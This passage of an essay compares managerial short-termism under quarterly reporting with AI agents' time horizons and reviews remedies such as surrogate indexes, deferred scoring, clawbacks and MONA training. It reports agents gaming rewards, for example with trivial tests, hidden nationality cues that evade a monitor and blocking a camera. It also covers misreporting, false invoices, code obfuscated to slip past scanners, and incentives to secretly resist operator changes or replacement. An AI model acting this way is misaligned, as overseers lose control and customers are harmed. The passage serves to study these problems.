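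The best evidence that frequent reporting does harm comes from *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), by Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam. The paper covers US companies between 1950 and 1970, as reporting went from once a year to twice and then four times. Companies that began to report more often cut investment substantially compared with companies whose reporting hadn't changed. Their sales growth later weakened, which suggests they had given up useful projects and not just waste.

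The cuts were in fixed assets such as buildings and machines. Such cuts add little to the profit in the next report, so managers may have been responding less to a profit target than to investors who wanted returns sooner.

Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal (2017) found no such effect in the United Kingdom, which required quarterly reports from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Companies' investment didn't change significantly when the rule began or ended. Fewer than 10 percent of companies had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015, and those that stopped lost some of the analysts who followed them.

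The two results are compatible, because British companies could meet the rule by describing how business was going, without giving any profit figures. Managers have little reason to cut spending before a report that doesn't show profit. American quarterly reports do show it, so the older American study may be the better guide to the pressure such reports put on managers, even though companies and investors have changed a lot since 1970.

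In 2026 the SEC, under its chair Paul Atkins, proposed letting US companies report twice a year. Investors have mostly opposed the plan. In June, *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll* (Cohn, 2026) reported a survey in which most investors wanted to keep quarterly reports. In July, three groups representing investment professionals and financial planners warned that half-yearly reports would widen gaps in what investors know and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*).

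The SEC also received more than 200,000 public comments, and a count by Ohio State found 99 percent of them opposed. These figures come from *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), on the website of Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the plan. Atkins replied that the comments reflected a misunderstanding of the proposal, and the campaign expected the SEC to go ahead. The campaign had urged people to comment, so the June survey is a better guide to what investors in general think. Neither the survey nor the comments can show whether quarterly reports make managers short-sighted.

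The United States had half-yearly reporting until the SEC moved to quarterly reports in 1970. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that letting companies choose between the two could make reporting less standardized. The plan to give them that choice was still a proposal in early October, when Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, wrote that no federal rule proposal had ever met so much opposition.

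If the SEC adopts the plan, the British experience suggests that few companies will switch. A company that stops reporting quarterly while its competitors continue may look as if it has something to hide. Those that switch will still face forecasts twice a year, and their executives' shares will vest on the same dates as before.

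## Ways to lengthen an agent's horizon, and reasons not to

Changing an agent's rewards and their timing, as boards do for managers, may help if its task or training rewards quick results. But agents also forget promises and fail to look ahead, and a better reward won't help a model that has finished training and no longer has the relevant facts in its context window.

### Changing the task

If the end date makes cheating worthwhile, the operator can change the score, for example by crediting the agent for each customer it still has on the last day. This is still a proposal, and a better score doesn't guarantee better decisions. Claude Opus 4.8 hoarded cash in the football simulation even though surplus cash counted for less.

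The operator can also make the end date uncertain. Suppose the business has a 1-in-52 chance of closing each week. An average run still lasts about a year, but the customer in the refund example is now worth about $25.50 no matter which week it is, so driving her away to save $3 never makes financial sense. But final balances would depend heavily on luck, because about 18 percent of runs would end within ten weeks and 13 percent would last more than two years. A tester could reduce the role of luck by giving every agent the same set of hidden end dates.

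Evidence from repeated games is mixed on whether agents respond to the chance of another round. Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted to it, but GPT-4o mini barely did.

A separate budget for refunds, also untested, would work even on a very impatient agent. Andon Labs estimates that an agent gains at most about $424 a run by refusing refunds. The operator could put that sum in an account that the agent can spend only on refunds, and leave any unspent money out of the final balance, so that the agent would gain nothing by refusing.

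The agent would also have no financial reason to turn down false claims. To give it one, the operator could let it keep 20 percent of whatever it doesn't spend, so that refusing a $3 refund gains it 60 cents. If a refusal is sure to lose the customer, the agent does better to pay the refund when two or more weeks are left. If one refusal in ten loses the customer, the agent does better to pay when more than 12 weeks are left, compared with more than 60 when it bears the full cost of the refund.

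Limiting one kind of generosity can increase another. In the second phase of its office-shop experiment, Anthropic added a second AI agent as a manager to set targets for the shop agent and review financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied. Both agents ran on the same model, which may be why the manager was nearly as lenient as the agent it supervised.

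### Changing the training and the harness

For agents that learned their habits from short episodes, the remedies are longer episodes and the correction for time limits. Researchers have tested both, but only on other tasks, such as reproducing research papers and controlling simulated robots.

To keep an agent from forgetting its promises, the harness could record each one with its amount and due date, then show it to the agent on that date. Anthropic gave its shop agent something similar: a system for tracking customers and orders, a tool for setting reminders, and a constant display of what each item had cost. The business improved, but Anthropic also switched to newer models and changed the instructions, so the effect of these tools alone is unknown.

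Anthropic found that forcing the agent to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. Before quoting a price or delivery time, the agent had to check both with its research tools. Prices rose and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic. A harness could also pay refunds automatically once the agent has promised them. This would protect customers from the agent's short-sightedness without lengthening its horizon.

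A visible reputation measure should help an agent that doesn't know the consequences of its conduct. Some agents in the online-shop simulation gave up profit to protect their ratings. The results were less encouraging in the startup simulation by He and colleagues, where agents could look up how much each client trusted them, and trust brought easier and better-paid jobs. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early, but most spread their work across clients and ended with little trust from any of them. The agent kept a list of clients to favor in only six of the 30 runs whose notes the researchers classified.

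A reminder takes less effort than either. Jung and colleagues measured how much more often a model cooperated with generous opponents than with exploitative ones. For Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, a one-sentence reminder of the total score widened the gap from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same sentence did not help a model without training in long reasoning. Telling reasoning models that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by about 12 points, compared with 4 for the other models. Reminders can't help an agent that has already thought about the future and concluded that it would lose nothing by refusing, as Claude Opus 5 apparently did.

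### How Google priced the harm from too many ads

An operator who wants to credit an agent for goodwill has to know what the goodwill is worth. Google had a similar problem with the ads on its search page. Extra ads bring in money at once, but people who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Good ads can teach people to pay more attention to ads, which is called ads sightedness.

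Suppose a website shows 20 percent more ads, and users eventually become 25 percent less likely to click on each one. If the click rate approaches its new level exponentially, with a time constant of 60 days, revenue changes as follows.

| Time since the change | Fall in clicks per ad | Ad revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | 20% higher |
| 2 weeks | 5% | 14% higher |
| 3 months | 19% | 3% lower |
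| Eventually | 25% | 10% lower |

A company that tested the change for two weeks would keep the extra ads and lose money.

Running the test for longer isn't enough to measure what users have learned, because the two groups see different ads, and the direct effect of that difference changes with the season and with other updates to the site. These changes can be larger than the effect of the learning. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes Google's solution. After the test, Google showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before.

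This takes months to give an answer, so the researchers added another group, drawn afresh each day from ordinary users. Each day's group saw the same extra ads as the long-term group but had almost no earlier exposure to them. By comparing the two groups, the researchers could follow the learning as it happened. In ten tests of different ad loads and rankings, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially.

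Each study took about three months, so Google had few results to learn from. Hohnhold and colleagues used them to build simple models that predict the long-term effect from measures available early. The important measures were the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015, *Focus on the Long-Term*).

Google then used the predictions to decide which changes to launch. In 2011 it changed the auction that selects and orders ads to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years, and reported that both users and the business benefited. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) applied the same experimental design to ad density on LinkedIn in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*.

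A business could estimate what refusing refunds costs it in a similar way. It would refuse small refunds to one random group of customers and pay them to another, then treat both groups identically and compare how many still buy. If 20 percent of customers leave after getting a refund and 30 percent leave after being refused one, about 290 customers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A few vending machines could not supply that many customers, but an operator with many shops could run the experiment and tell every agent the result. The experiment would measure the loss of customers directly, which avoids most of the noise that makes final balances uninformative about refunds.

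Google's models predicted the effects of changes in ad quality well, but Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the look of the page much harder to model. This limit matters more for agents than it did for Google, whose engineers knew about it and could be careful. An agent rewarded on the prediction might make whatever changes to the page the model overvalued.

### Predicting a late result from several early ones

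*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out when early measures can stand in for a late one. The method uses two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that recorded early results but hasn't run long enough to record the late one. The other comes from older records that contain both. The researcher uses the older records to learn how the early results predict the late one, then uses that relationship to predict the late result for everyone in the experiment. The predicted result is the surrogate index.

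In the simplest case, the estimated long-term effect is

effect = w₁ × (change in early measure 1) + w₂ × (change in early measure 2) + …

where the weights w come from the older records. Suppose a shop's records show that each extra order in a customer's first month goes with $6 more profit over the year, and each extra rating point with $2 more. In a one-month trial, a generous refund policy raises orders by 0.1 per customer and ratings by half a point. The index puts the policy's value at $0.60 + $1.00, or $1.60 per customer.

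Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The program had assigned people at random, and over the nine years that researchers followed them, it raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid the data from the later years and predicted it from the early years, using records from three other places in California. The table also shows the result of assuming that the early effect would last.

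| Early results used | Effect if the early gain lasted | Effect according to the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The early gains faded, so the estimate at 18 months was nearly doubled by assuming they would last. The index was already close to the true value at that point, seven and a half years before the direct measurement, and was also more precise.

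The method needs a fair comparison between the people who got the treatment and those who didn't, which random assignment provides. It also needs two stronger assumptions. The first, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late result only through the early measures. Two customers with the same early orders and ratings should then be worth the same later, whichever refund policy they experienced. The second, called comparability, is that the early measures predict the late result in the experiment just as they did in the older records.

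An agent rewarded on the index could break both assumptions. Suppose it gives each customer a 50-cent coupon for raising their rating by one point. The index rises by $2, but customers buy no more than before, so the shop loses 50 cents on each. Surrogacy fails because a bought rating doesn't show that the customer is satisfied, and comparability fails because the older records contain no bought ratings. Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which clicks predict sales until someone introduces clickbait.

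Adding measures helps, since an agent that buys ratings may find it harder to fake repeat orders too. But the assumptions can't be tested with the two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the late result. If the late result has no natural limits, the data put no limit on the size of the error either. Athey and colleagues could check surrogacy only because they had data from the later years. When they used nine months of early results or less, the program still predicted later employment after they controlled for the early measures, so surrogacy failed.

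The index is therefore safer for comparing a few refund policies than for training an agent on thousands of attempts, where the agent can learn to exploit any flaw in it. A developer who trains on the index should let some runs continue to the end and compare the prediction with the real result. If the gap grows during training, the agent is probably learning to raise the index without helping the business.

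### Deferred pay and clawbacks for agents

In training, a developer can do the equivalent of deferring a manager's pay by waiting before scoring a decision. If the developer scores the $3 refusal after three weeks, refusing looks $1.50 better than paying, but after 12 weeks it looks $3 worse.

Waiting helps only because it provides extra information. A model in training doesn't need money sooner, and without a discount factor a reward has the same effect whenever the developer calculates it. If the developer calculated the three-week score nine weeks late, training would still encourage the refusal.

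The closest thing to a test of deferral is an experiment that trained chatbots on ratings given after the outcome. These chatbots made fewer false claims, but the outcomes were simulated. In a real business, the developer would have to store everything the model read and wrote, wait months, and then train a model that might have changed in the meantime. Longer waits also give luck more influence over the outcome, as they do with the value of managers' shares.

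A clawback in training would mean penalizing an earlier action once someone discovers the harm. The developer has to trace the harm to the action and make the penalty large enough to account for harm that nobody discovers. Suppose a lie to a supplier saves an agent $20, and the developer catches one such lie in ten. Taking back the $20 leaves an average gain of $18, so training still encourages lying. To discourage it, the penalty has to exceed $200. A developer can make the penalty as large as necessary, whereas the American clawback rule recovers only pay that executives should not have received.

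But a large penalty also strengthens the incentive to avoid getting caught. When companies adopted clawbacks for false accounts, managers adjusted the accounts less but cut useful spending more. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger in training a model against a monitor. If a scanner catches an agent sending malicious code, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The paper compares this to antibiotic resistance, since weak monitoring removes only the misconduct it can detect. Nobody seems to have tested a clawback directly on agents.

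Neither design changes a finished model's behavior unless the model is told about it. A manager behaves differently today because of money expected in three years, but a deployed agent's behavior depends on its training and the text in its context window, so a payment into an account next year doesn't affect its choices this year. The operator can tell the agent that its score will include next year's sales, but then the effect comes from the instruction, and only if the agent pursues the score it is told about. The operator can also use next year's results to train a later version, but that doesn't help this year's customers.

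### Training one step at a time

Some researchers want to train agents to look less far ahead. An agent that learns from distant results may find plans that score well for reasons nobody intended, and people may not understand the plans well enough to object. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't want by taking two or more steps, none of which is sufficient alone.

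Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It replaces the later rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning with an overseer's opinion:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of this action

The overseer approves an action if it seems likely to help later, and has to judge this before seeing how things turn out.

An agent trained this way can still act for the long term, but it looks only as far ahead as its overseer does. In the refund example, refusing brings in $3 at once. If the overseer expects a refusal to cost $20 in later sales and sets the approval accordingly, the agent learns to give the refund. It learns to refuse if the overseer wrongly believes that customers never leave.

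Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing correct tests and a program that passed them, but not for making the tests thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The setting is less realistic because the researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

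In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, the model chose correctly about as often as it could without knowing the applicant's nationality.

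The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If it blocked the camera with one box, it could push in a second and score twice. With good approval, agents that looked one step ahead did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, agents began to block the camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for this setting from the data released with the original study. Agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 percent of cases, while those trained with MONA never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9 percent. The MONA agents' overseer was perfect. When Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behavior, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly in only 11.9 percent of cases. It may have needed more training, since Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared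 with about a million in the original study.

MONA rules out good plans along with bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. A business agent trained with MONA might likewise miss a strategy that its overseer didn't understand, which is a real loss when the final balance accurately measures success. MONA also can't prevent a cheat that takes a single step, such as telling a customer that a television has a feature it lacks.

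Ratings given after the outcome do help with that kind of lie, but Farquhar and colleagues warn against them because such ratings make the reward depend on real results again. In one test, they based the approval of each loan summary on the decision a second, fixed model made after reading it. The agent learned to influence that model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. The same objection applies to deferred scoring and the surrogate index, which also depend on what happens after the action. A developer has to decide whether it is more dangerous for an agent to neglect late consequences or to find hidden ways to produce them.

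Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems available in January 2025, because people could still detect most reward hacking and limit the harm. They expected it to become useful as models grew more capable, or sooner where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Models have become much more capable since then.

### Longer horizons, power and correction

The other worry is that a longer horizon could make an agent harder to control. Money, access to systems and influence over people help with almost any goal, but mostly later on. Correcting an agent or shutting it down mostly reduces what it would have achieved later. An agent that gives more weight to the future therefore has more to gain from acquiring power and more to lose from being corrected or shut down.

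The arithmetic is the same as for the refund. Suppose an operator plans to change an agent's pricing rules, and the agent expects the change to cost the business $10 a week. With $50 worth of effort, the agent could keep the old rules running without the operator noticing. It would lose $10 if it counted only four weeks, but gain $350 if it counted 40.

A proof by Farquhar and colleagues supports part of this argument. An agent trained in the ordinary way can raise the total that training maximizes by controlling any later situation or reward, but an agent trained with MONA can do so only by controlling the current situation, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to set up a future cheat, though it still has one to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a capable agent trained in the ordinary way might prevent people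 from correcting it.

The proof is about what training rewards, which may not be exactly what a model pursues. A model could resist correction because of a character it picked up elsewhere in training, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA wouldn't rule this out. A model trained on full business years might also learn to look after customers without considering its own survival. None of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments let an agent resist correction, so they can't show how often longer training would lead to it.

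A short horizon doesn't by itself make an agent safe either. Qwen 3.8 sent its false invoices in a test that lasted only 72 hours. An agent with a long horizon may stay honest to protect its reputation, but only while it expects to be caught if it cheats. It can also wait to cheat until it expects not to be caught.

An operator can also reward an agent for the business's future without rewarding it for staying in charge. Adding credit to the agent's score for customers who remain at the end gives it a reason to pay refunds, and the credit doesn't depend on which agent runs the shop next year. A bonus for each further year in the job would give the agent a reason to resist replacement. The customer credit can still do this if the agent expects its replacement to lose customers before the final count. The operator could remove that reason by fixing the credit for existing customers when it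 replaces the agent.
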